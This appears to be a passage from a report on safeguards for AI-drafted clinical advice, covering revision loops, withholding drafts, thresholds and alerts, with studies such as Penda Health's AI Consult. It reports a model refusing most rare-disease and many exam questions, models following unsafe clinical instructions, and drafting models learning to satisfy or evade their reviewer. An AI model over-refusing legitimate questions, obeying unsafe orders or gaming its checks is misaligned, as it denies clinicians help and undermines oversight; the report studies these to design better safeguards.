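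Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM, so the reviewer should look for missing actions as well as wrong ones. Nearly all models were worse at including necessary actions than at avoiding wrong ones. A reviewer that only deletes objectionable sentences would leave most of the severe errors in place and could add new ones.

The figure needs some qualification. The benchmark's automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions were in counselling and follow-up, which Wu and colleagues suggest both models and generalist physicians may not see as part of answering the question. But counselling is central to an ethics review, and the conversation about the goals of treatment, which the cancer draft left out, is a form of it.

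### How much of the draft to change

Some faults are confined to one passage. If a letter to an employer discloses a diagnosis without permission, the system can delete the sentence that discloses it. Changing only that passage is quick and preserves the parts of the draft that were already correct.

When a draft omits something, there is no faulty passage to replace, and adding the missing information may affect other parts. If the cancer draft had ended with "Cancel further oncology appointments," inserting the patient's request at the top would result in an answer with one line acknowledging the wish and another closing off the discussion. The model needs the whole draft to fix this.

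A reasonable compromise is to let the model read everything but change only what the finding requires. Ordinary software can then compare the two versions and list every difference for the reviewer. In the first round of the cancer example, that comparison would have shown that the reasons about survival and toxicity were missing, even if the reviewer had looked only for the patient's request. With any approach, the recheck should cover the whole answer.

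### How many attempts to allow

Allowing more attempts makes it more likely that the model will correct the fault, but also that the reviewer will miss it. Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of faulty drafts, as in the earlier example, and the model rewords the draft each time without fixing the fault. If the rechecks are independent, the chance that a faulty version gets through within *n* rechecks is 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>.

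| Rechecks allowed | Chance that an uncorrected fault gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

In practice, rechecks are not independent. A reviewer tends to give similar versions the same verdict, which lowers these figures, while a model that learns from each rejection what the reviewer will accept may raise them. Either way, a long revision loop can select the version that best evades the check.

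Two or three attempts seem a sensible starting point. A hospital can then check its records to see how often a third attempt fixes a fault that the second did not. The system can also stop early if a new version has the same fault as the last one, since repeating the instruction is unlikely to help.

The designer has to choose the fallback in advance. Otherwise, the last version may reach the clinician just because the loop has ended, and it would look the same as a draft that had passed. If the fallback is to show a draft with a warning, an earlier version may be better than the last. The original cancer draft gives all its reasons and has only one known omission, so showing it alongside the finding would serve the oncologist better than showing the first revision.

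### A reminder before the draft

Putting a warning in the prompt, before the model writes anything, takes less computation than having it revise a draft. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) tested this at Mount Sinai in New York in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*. They gave 20 language models cases containing an unsafe request, such as proceeding without consent, disclosing identifiable information or overriding a do-not-resuscitate order. The models had to choose among four actions, two harmful and two safe.

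The study used 501 variants of invented cases and 100 cases based on real hospital discharge recommendations. In one of the discharge cases, the record called for a follow-up visit and blood tests within a week, but the model was asked not to arrange them, to reduce workload. Some prompts added social pressure, such as an order from a superior or an assurance that someone else would take responsibility. Some also included a short reminder to "verify or escalate rather than proceed" if a choice conflicted with policy or patient safety. The study ran each combination ten times, producing about 10 million answers.

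| Cases | Harmful choices without a reminder | Harmful choices with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Invented | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Based on real discharge records | 46.6% | 24.5% |

After the study appeared in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, Market Business News reported that reminders helped 19 of the 20 models. Pressure from a superior had a smaller effect than the reminder, raising harmful choices by less than two percentage points over a neutral prompt. Many models therefore followed an unsafe request even without pressure.

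A reminder needs no reviewer and adds almost no delay, so there is little reason to leave it out. But in the cases closest to hospital work, the models still chose a harmful action about a quarter of the time. In about a fifth of the ten-run groups, the model did not give the same category of answer every time. Some of these groups mixed safe and harmful choices, so a system that passes a test once may fail it the next time.

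The study used multiple-choice questions, so it does not show whether a reminder would prevent omissions in a written answer. Wu and colleagues provide some evidence on this in NOHARM, where a prompt asking for complete recommendations improved general-purpose models but worsened specialised clinical tools, probably because those tools already had carefully tailored instructions. General instructions can also have side effects. Yang and colleagues found that "first, do no harm" lowered most models' scores on autonomy.

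The main difference is that a revision loop can respond to what a draft contains, while a reminder cannot, because the hospital writes it before the draft exists. A reminder can include a general instruction such as "respect the patient's wishes", but not the fact that this draft ignores a note from 3 March. It also leaves no finding to show whether it worked. None of these studies compares a reminder with a revision loop on the same cases. The two are easy to combine, as in g-AMIE, where the interviewing model has its instruction and the guardrail agent checks whether the model followed it.

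### How revision goes wrong

The first revision of the cancer draft added a respectful phrase but left the fault in place. AI reviewers may be especially likely to accept such a change if they rely on a general impression of the answer, as the grader in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* seems to have done, because more courteous wording can improve that impression. The recheck can instead use a narrow question, such as "Does the draft state that the patient asked for all available treatment?", and require the reviewer to quote the sentence that does so. If the reviewer cannot find one, the draft fails.

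Revision can also remove or damage content that the clinician needs. In the g-AMIE trial, the overseeing physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, but their edits did not improve the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 93.3% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the editors and the raters may have had different purposes in mind, such as billing or communication with patients.

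The version comparison described above helps here, especially if the system also lists the original draft's clinical statements and requires the new version to keep each one or explain its removal. Medical quality still needs a separate check. In a small pilot by Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, an emergency physician reviewed 30 answers that had passed the safety rules and judged 5 potentially harmful, all because of clinical reasoning errors that the rules did not cover.

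A subtler problem is that the model may abandon a sound recommendation to please the reviewer, because the finding seems to call for a different one. If developers train the model on the reviewer's verdicts, it can learn to do this habitually. *ClinAuth* warns that common training methods can encourage models to seek approval, so that they stay silent about a harmful decision to avoid conflict or a penalty. A model that learned to avoid ethics findings might omit any mention of the patient's wishes that could prompt one.

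The Mount Sinai results show that models readily follow bad instructions, and an instruction to revise can be one. If the reviewer relied on an outdated note, a model that simply complies will build the mistake into its new draft. The instruction should therefore let the model keep its draft and cite evidence from the record that the finding is wrong. If the reviewer still disagrees, a person can decide. To catch drafts written only to satisfy the reviewer, a second reviewer that has not seen the finding can check the final version, and clinicians can regularly read a sample of drafts that passed. It also helps to keep the reviewer's verdicts out of the drafting model's training data, or at least to test the trained model with a different reviewer.

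Revision delays only the drafts that the reviewer flags, which were 67 of 1,000 in the earlier example. The other 933 would wait for one check. Each round of revision adds the time needed to write a new answer and check it. That delay hardly matters for a decision about palliative care, which the oncologist and patient may discuss over several days, but even a short wait for advice on antibiotics could harm the student with bacterial meningitis. Setting a time limit as well as a limit on attempts solves most of this problem. In an emergency, the system can skip revision and show the draft at once with the finding beside it.

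The remaining failure, in which reviewers' objections conflict, is the hardest to see because the answer looks better than before. Suppose one reviewer checks the cancer draft for autonomy and another for non-maleficence. The first objects that the draft overrides the patient's wish, so the model recommends chemotherapy. The second then objects to the toxicity, and the model goes back to palliative care. The final recommendation would depend on when the loop stopped, but the oncologist would see only a fluent answer that didn't mention the conflict.

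Something similar happens with clinical disagreements. The Russian article *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026) describes an Israeli study of six commercial models, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Most of the unnecessary tests the models recommended involved two procedures. One was thyroid ultrasound, where two American medical bodies disagree about examining small nodules. In the same disputed situations, one model recommended an unnecessary test less than 10% of the time and another 80% of the time. Guy Laban, one of the researchers, observed that users often take a chatbot's answer as a single authoritative opinion. Someone who consulted only one model would have had no reason to suspect a dispute, and polishing its answer would not have revealed one.

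More rounds of revision cannot resolve a disagreement about values. When a fix for one finding triggers the opposite finding, the system should stop revising, keep both versions and refer the question to someone with the authority to decide. If that person is the clinician, the answer should explain the disagreement in a form they can understand quickly. In the cancer case, it could say that the medical evidence favours palliative care, that the patient has asked for treatment anyway, and that the choice depends on how much a small chance of longer life is worth to the patient.

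## Withholding an answer before the clinician sees it

If revision fails, the system can keep the draft from the clinician. The designer then has to decide what triggers the block, what appears in the draft's place, and whether anyone can release the original.

### Thresholds and false blocks

Some triggers are fixed rules, such as blocking any draft that contains another patient's record number. Others use a score. Jamil, Kavak and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support*, present TurkishMedLLM, a language model that answers medical questions in Turkish under a clinician's supervision. Its last safety step follows a short formula:

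> *ŷ* = *y* if Safe(*y*, *C*) ≥ *τ*
>
> *ŷ* = *y*<sub>safe</sub> if Safe(*y*, *C*) < *τ*

Here *y* is the draft and *C* is the set of medical passages the system retrieved to support it. Safe(*y*, *C*) is the draft's safety score, *τ* (tau) is the threshold, and *ŷ* is what the user receives. If the score reaches the threshold, the user gets the draft. Otherwise the user gets *y*<sub>safe</sub>, a revised or cautionary text. With a threshold of 0.7, the system would replace a draft that scores 0.68.

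The score covers several requirements, including whether the retrieved passages support the answer and whether the answer avoids unsupported diagnoses and doses. A hospital could add ethical requirements to the score, but a draft that reveals another patient's diagnosis might still pass because it is accurate and well sourced. Serious ethical faults therefore need their own rule or threshold.

Raising the threshold catches more faults but also blocks more sound drafts. The table below continues the earlier example of 1,000 drafts a day, of which 20 are faulty. The middle row shows the reviewer from that example, and the other two rows are invented.

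| Threshold | Faulty drafts shown | Sound drafts withheld | Withheld drafts that were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 55% |
| 0.7 | 2 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 1 of 20 | 196 of 980 | 9% |

Moving from 0.5 to 0.7 stops six more faulty drafts and causes 39 more false blocks, while moving from 0.7 to 0.9 stops only one more faulty draft and causes 147 more false blocks.

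Whether to withhold a draft depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Let *p* be the probability that a draft is faulty, *H* the harm of showing a faulty draft, and *B* the harm of withholding a sound one. Withholding does less expected harm than showing the draft when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, that is, when *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*). If showing a faulty draft is nine times as harmful as withholding a sound one, the system should withhold any draft with more than a 10% chance of a fault. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. The calculation is somewhat biased towards withholding because it treats a faulty draft as worthless, whereas the cancer draft, for example, contains a useful assessment despite its fault.

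A yes-or-no threshold also has no category for drafts that are acceptable with a caveat. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests AI reviewers on recommendations for tumour boards, the meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment. One of its labels, "Partially Supported", is for recommendations that need a qualified clinician's review. An AI reviewer can fail by rejecting these outright or by passing them without the caveat.

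Some filters perform poorly at any useful threshold. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* tested one on chatbots that help patients prepare for a colonoscopy. Whenever an AI judge classed an answer as incorrect, the filter replaced it with advice to contact a health provider. For Mistral Large, a relatively weak model, this caught 53 of 80 errors and cut the error rate from 31.9% to 10.8%. For OpenAI's stronger o3, it caught only 3 of 15 errors. Even without counting false deferrals, the study found the filter impractical because too many harmful errors remained.

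Both error rates can also be high at once. In simulations for *ClinAuth*, models decided whether a physician's treatment decisions could go into the patient's record. They refused 17% of correct treatments and let through 37% of fatal errors. Changing a threshold can lower one rate only by raising the other, so the hospital needs a better reviewer to reduce both.

### Why bad advice is hard to discount

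The main argument for withholding is that clinicians find bad advice hard to disregard once they have seen it. The best-known test of this is the randomised study mentioned earlier, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023). In it, 457 hospital clinicians reviewed cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were as causes. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, including one that rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

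The clinicians' accuracy was 73% unaided and 61.7% with the biased models. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* reported that clinicians still scored 9.1 percentage points below their unaided level when they saw explanations showing that the models relied on irrelevant features, such as body fat. The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost.

Those models predated today's chatbots, but newer trials have produced similar results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had 20 hours of training in using AI critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Those given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73.3%.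 In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% in the most experienced group and from 79.7% to 19.8% in the least experienced. The effect is not universal. The 2026 pilot study contrasts its results with those of Küper and colleagues, whose 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice.

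All of these experiments tested wrong diagnoses or ratings, but some ethical faults might influence clinicians in the same way. If a draft asserts without evidence that a patient cannot make her own decisions, a doctor who reads it may take her next refusal less seriously. A warning might not undo that impression.

Hiding poor advice improves decisions only if the clinician does better without it. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated hiding such advice using emergency department records. A second model, the auditor, hid predictions likely to be wrong or uncertain. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

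| Simulated task at Vanderbilt University Medical Center | Clinician alone | All AI predictions shown | Best result with some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge, with a realistic AI weaker than the clinicians | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Triage, with an artificially accurate AI | 0.772 | 0.941 | 0.842 |

Hiding some predictions gave the best result with the weaker AI but removed much of the benefit of the stronger one. The researchers simulated the clinicians' responses using programmed rules, so this contrast matters more than the exact figures. As medical models improve, there is less reason to hide their clinical advice, but a model may still be less reliable about a patient's wishes than a clinician who has spoken to the patient.

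### What the clinician sees instead

There are four main forms of withholding, shown here with the pancreatic cancer draft.

| Form | What the oncologist sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silent withholding | Nothing, or a general message such as "No recommendation is available" | The oncologist cannot distinguish an ethical objection from a technical fault or a lack of evidence |
| Disclosed withholding | A notice that the system withheld a draft, with the reason | The assessment of survival and toxicity is missing |
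| Partial redaction | The assessment, without the recommendation for palliative care | The remaining text may look complete or influence the decision by itself |
| Release on request | A notice and a way to open the draft | Opening it may become routine |

Silent withholding is the hardest to justify. If the software normally volunteers advice, a clinician may take its absence to mean there is nothing to worry about. Disclosure may also improve the clinician's work. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 members of the public whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. The AI's predictions were uncertain for every photograph, and it had deferred to a human. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when a message told them the AI had deferred. The researchers suggest that the message made people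 concentrate harder. Participants tended to be less accurate when they were also shown the AI's prediction.

The result was less reassuring when the system hid only part of its output. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure with any combination of three possible causes, each with its own treatment. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system replaced the wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you" and showed the rest. The table shows the decisions for which the AI's prediction was potentially harmful.

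| What the clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Before starting, these clinicians had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the condition was present. The researchers suggest that some still took it as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the visible predictions came to mind more easily. The rate of missed treatments was 2 points above its usual level among clinicians who had used decision support before and 13 points above it among the others, but the study was too small to test that difference properly.

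The experiment also favored withholding. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so about 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong. In the hypothetical example with a threshold of 0.7, only 27% of withheld drafts are faulty, so a hospital with a reviewer like that would lose far more good advice.

A deferral message should therefore state which question remains open. For the cancer draft, it could read:

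> The system withheld a draft about treatment because the draft did not mention the patient's request of 3 March for all available treatment. This does not mean that no treatment is suitable. Please assess the options yourself.

This wording is untested, but it gives the oncologist the fact that the draft left out. Sometimes the reason has to be less specific. If a draft revealed another patient's HIV status, a message explaining exactly what it contained would repeat the breach.

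Partial redaction works best when the remaining text doesn't depend on the hidden part. Removing an employer's address from a clinical summary is usually safe, but removing one diagnosis from a list of three could reproduce the problem in the 2025 experiment. In that case, the system should mark the gap and name the condition the clinician still has to consider.

Letting clinicians open a withheld draft on request preserves access but brings back some of the risk that they will anchor on bad advice. The system could ask them to record their own view first. That would not remove the risk entirely, since the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* sometimes abandoned correct estimates they had already given.

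### What withholding costs

Withholding a draft keeps its incorrect content from the clinician but doesn't supply anything the draft left out. Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM tests were omissions, and so is the fault in the cancer draft. If the system hides that draft silently, the oncologist still doesn't learn about the patient's request. Automation bias is therefore a much better reason to withhold a draft that recommends something wrong than one that leaves something out.

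Withholding an answer also keeps the oncologist from seeing and contesting the finding behind it. If a finding relies on an outdated note, an oncologist who sees it beside the draft can override it, and the hospital learns of the reviewer's mistake from the override. Withholding produces no overrides, so a reviewer that blocks 49 sound answers a day could appear to work well until someone reads a sample of the blocked answers.

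Clinicians can also make better use of flawed advice when the system signals doubt about it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, in which half of ChatGPT's recommendations contained deliberate errors. Physicians who also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. The trial did not test withholding the flawed recommendations, so it does not show whether withholding works better than signalling doubt.

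### Refusals of legitimate clinical questions

A hospital may be withholding answers unintentionally, because the AI model or the vendor's filter can refuse a question before the hospital's own reviewer sees a draft. Refusal rates vary by model and language. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o explicitly refused 0.44% of questions overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

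*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher rates for Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and compares it with two earlier Claude models and GPT-5.

| Question set | Refused by Fable 5 | Highest rate among the other three models |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 20.0% | 0% |
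| MedXpertQA, text questions (specialist exams) | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| RareBench (rare disease diagnosis) | 99.4% | 0% |

These refusals did not reflect a lack of knowledge. Fable 5 was right on 96.6% of the MedQA questions it answered. For 39 of the 305 MedXpertQA questions it refused, the response already contained substantial clinical reasoning when it was blocked. The refusals were also inconsistent. One RareBench subset included three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, and the model answered two and refused the third.

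Anthropic describes safeguards against the misuse of biology, but the refused questions included ordinary exam topics and inherited metabolic diseases in children. Okonkwo and colleagues could not determine the cause of the refusals. They asked each question only once, and other versions of the model may behave differently.

Rewording the request rarely helped. The original RareBench prompt described the model as a clinical decision support system assisting a specialist. When the researchers removed that role and asked plainly for likely diagnoses, the model still refused 90.7% of the cases it had refused before. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), claims of professional authority even made four small models refuse legitimate requests more often. That study concerned criminal law, but it suggests that medicine probably has the same problem.

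General content filters cause a related problem because they screen for sensitive subjects, which are common in clinical records. In *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, researchers sent 200 emergency department notes to GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service. Azure's filter, which covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, prevented a usable response to three of them (1.5%). Notes about suicide attempts or sexual assaults are especially likely to contain the language that such filters target. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information* likewise found that an Azure chatbot's restricted configuration left some real questions from a sexual health clinic unanswered.

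Models can also refuse to answer questions about drugs. *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models* asked models how to use a wheel filter, which makes injecting drugs less dangerous by removing particles. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 answered, but Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 refused. Refusing withholds advice that could reduce harm to people who will inject drugs anyway.

Withholding answers can also affect some patient groups more than others. In *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 3 of 21 prompts that mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and none of the 17 that did not. These numbers are too small to establish a rate, but they are a reason for hospitals to compare false blocks across patient groups. Otherwise, a reviewer meant to protect patients from discrimination could give some of them less help. Unequal withholding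 is not inevitable, since in the simulations by Brown and colleagues, hiding the realistic AI's predictions more often made decisions fairer.

A hospital can reduce these problems by testing its vendor's model on its own difficult notes and recording refusals separately from wrong answers. It can also send refused questions to another approved model. Okonkwo and colleagues logged 1,945 refusals and found no sign of the automatic fallback that Anthropic describes, so a hospital should check that its fallback works.

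### Whether hiding an answer is paternalistic

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for that person's own good. Withholding a draft usually aims to protect the patient, so it isn't strictly paternalistic towards the clinician. But it does treat a trained professional as unable to handle bad advice, even though doctors assess poor suggestions from colleagues all the time.

The objection is stronger because clinicians remain responsible for the decision. *Beyond Automation* argues that nobody can supervise an AI system properly without enough information and independence to challenge its output, and an oncologist cannot challenge a draft she never sees. But the experiments on automation bias show that professional training does not reliably protect people from bad advice. This gives hospitals a reason to control what their software displays, just as they control which drugs their pharmacies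 stock.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the clinician is entitled to information rather than to a particular draft. The system can then discard a badly written draft as long as it passes on the important facts in another form. The oncologist needs to know the medical assessment, the patient's request and the conflict between them. Hiding those facts would also be paternalistic towards the patient, who could not discuss them with a doctor who had never received them.

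Clinicians have less reason to object to a block if they helped design it and can ask someone to lift it than if it is a vendor's default that they cannot inspect.

### When withholding is defensible

The clearest case for withholding an answer is when it would breach another patient's privacy. Suppose the software retrieves the wrong record, and a draft about one patient includes the HIV result of another with the same surname. Displaying the draft, even with a warning, would disclose that result, and no later override could undo the disclosure. The clinician does not need the other patient's result. A reviewer can confirm the error by comparing record numbers, so false blocks should be rare.

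If a draft answer includes another patient's test result, deleting the result may not be enough, because the recommendation may depend on it. The system should withhold the whole draft, tell the clinician that it contained another patient's information, and write a new answer from the correct record. A sister's genetic test is a harder case because it may be both private and important to the patient's care, so a person should decide what the clinician can see.

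For other faults, withholding is defensible when all of these conditions hold:

- Seeing the draft would itself cause serious harm, or the draft recommends something clearly unacceptable and a warning is unlikely to be enough.
- Someone can verify the fault from the record without settling a contested ethical question.
- The clinician can safely decide without the draft in the time available.
- The message discloses the withholding, gives as much of the reason as it safely can, and names the question that remains open.
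- The clinician can quickly reach a person with the power to release the draft or its safe parts.
- Someone regularly reads a sample of withheld drafts and counts the false blocks, including by patient group.

A draft recommending a transfusion despite a valid, current refusal of blood could meet these conditions if revision had failed and the clinician had time to decide. The cancer draft does not meet them, because it contains useful information and the oncologist can judge the omission once someone points it out. Advice on antibiotics for the student with meningitis does not meet them either, if only because the clinician has too little time.

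## Showing an answer with a warning, a required reason or a hard stop

If the system shows the cancer draft with the finding, the designer has to decide how much effort it should take to override the finding.

### Four levels of force

| Form | What happens with the cancer draft |
|---|---|
| Passive note | A line beside the draft states that it omits the patient's request of 3 March. The oncologist can ignore the line. |
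| Pop-up | The finding covers the draft until the oncologist clicks to acknowledge it. |
| Written reason | The oncologist cannot accept the recommendation without typing why it is right to depart from the request. |
| Hard stop | The oncologist cannot accept the recommendation until a second person approves. |

The pop-up and the written reason are both soft stops, since the oncologist can get past them alone. Authors vary in how they use these terms. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, define a hard stop much as the table does, but *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies the term to any alert that a prescriber has to answer before moving on. Anyone comparing studies or products should check what the user had to do and disregard the label.

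Written reasons and hard stops work only where the software controls the next step, such as sending a referral, placing an order or copying the recommendation into the record. If an oncologist reads the draft recommendation in one program and places orders in another, the first program can display a warning but cannot delay or block the order.

### What carries over from other alerts

Almost all the evidence concerns alerts about clinicians' own decisions, such as a prescription they have just entered, whereas an ethics finding concerns a draft that an AI model wrote. An oncologist who has just opened an AI draft has less invested in it than a doctor has in their own prescription, and may accept criticism of it more readily. However, an oncologist who ignores an ethics finding may rely on the AI's judgment rather than on their own, as a doctor who ignores a drug alert would.

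The closest evidence on warnings about AI output comes from the trial described earlier, in which accuracy ratings and traffic-light colours beside ChatGPT's recommendations improved physicians' scores. Those notes were passive, but they concerned diagnostic accuracy, which is easier to show with a colour than a conflict about a patient's wishes is.

Alert fatigue is probably as much a problem for ethics warnings as for drug safety alerts, because it depends on how often warnings interrupt and how often they are right. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. It also cites a review that found many prescribing alerts clinically irrelevant. The studies of passive alerts all had positive results, but only interruptive alerts were tested in randomised trials.

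An ethics reviewer could easily cause the same fatigue. If each of the hypothetical reviewer's 67 daily flags opened a pop-up, clinicians would soon learn that nearly three in four flags are mistaken. The system could instead reserve pop-ups for the 22 drafts that score below 0.5 (12 of them faulty) and put a passive note on the other 45 (6 of them faulty). Severity also matters, since an uncertain finding that a draft ignores a patient's refusal of surgery may warrant a pop-up when an equally uncertain finding about tone does not.

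### AI Consult in Kenya

The largest test of graded warnings from a language model took place at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied Penda's tool, AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record as the clinician fills it in.

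A green tick means the model flagged no problems. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge, but they can then change or keep their decision. In this report's terms, a red alert is a soft stop without a required reason.

Penda spent much of its design work deciding when to interrupt clinicians. The developers first considered running the check only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert triggered a new check of unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert. The model also raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold but kept red for missing vital signs. Clinicians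 also needed the green tick, because without it they waited to see whether an alert was coming.

The timing problem would be at least as serious for ethics findings. A reminder that a patient wanted further treatment is much less useful after the oncologist has told her she won't get any.

#### The quality study

The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April. Penda gave AI Consult to about half of its clinicians. For the others, the tool ran in shadow mode, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. The researchers mainly measured response by the share of visits "left in red", where the model's last check of at least one part of the visit still produced a red alert.

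At first, the visible alerts made little difference, and between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended in red. Penda reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound, and tried to change how clinicians used them. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and clinical leaders discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Each clinician was also told what share of their own visits ended in red and their decile rank among their peers. The share of visits ending in red then fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among those without it.

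Independent physicians rated the records of a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The reductions in the first month were small enough to have been due to chance. The later ones were statistically significant but may not be due to coaching alone, because Penda also made the tool much faster in the first month after finding that its responses were reaching clinicians too late. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. Some clinicians never took to the tool, and among those who left the most visits in red, the rate of doing so rose again towards the end. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

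The colour of the final treatment alert only partly predicted treatment errors. Physicians found them in 68% of the visits where the alert was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green, so about a third of the treatments left in red had no significant error. For diagnostic tests, the colour did not predict errors. One clinician complained that the tool kept flagging injections in red even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything.

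#### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested AI Consult in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda facilities. This time, nobody added incentives or enforcement to increase its use. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts.

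| Panel's assessment | Share of the 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely safe and appropriate | 49.4% |
| Advice mostly safe and appropriate | 42.4% |
| Advice neutral | 4.0% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |

About 92% of the advice was therefore definitely or mostly sound, yet clinicians fully followed less than a fifth of it. The panel judged 71.6% of their decisions about whether to follow it to be unjustified. Still, clinicians completely disregarded fewer than a quarter of the alerts. Whether partial compliance is good enough depends on which part the clinician leaves out. An oncologist who adds "patient's wishes noted" to the record and sends the palliative care referral without talking to the patient has partly followed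 the finding but missed its purpose.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Clinicians with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans.

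Treatment failure would be a poor measure of whether an ethics warning works, because respecting a patient's refusal of surgery can make the medical outcome worse. A trial of ethics warnings would have to measure something closer to their aim, such as whether the clinician discussed the conflict with the patient before acting.

Together, the two studies suggest that clinicians heed a pop-up more when colleagues follow up on it. They do not prove this, because they measured clinicians' responses differently and no trial has randomly assigned the coaching.

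#### Unseen and mistaken warnings

A hospital can learn little from an ignored warning if it does not know whether anyone saw it. In the quality study, an infant who died had come in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen them, because the visit took place early in the first month, when the system did not yet display red alerts reliably or record acknowledgements. A hospital would need to repair the software if a warning never appeared, but coaching or a better warning may help if a clinician dismissed it.

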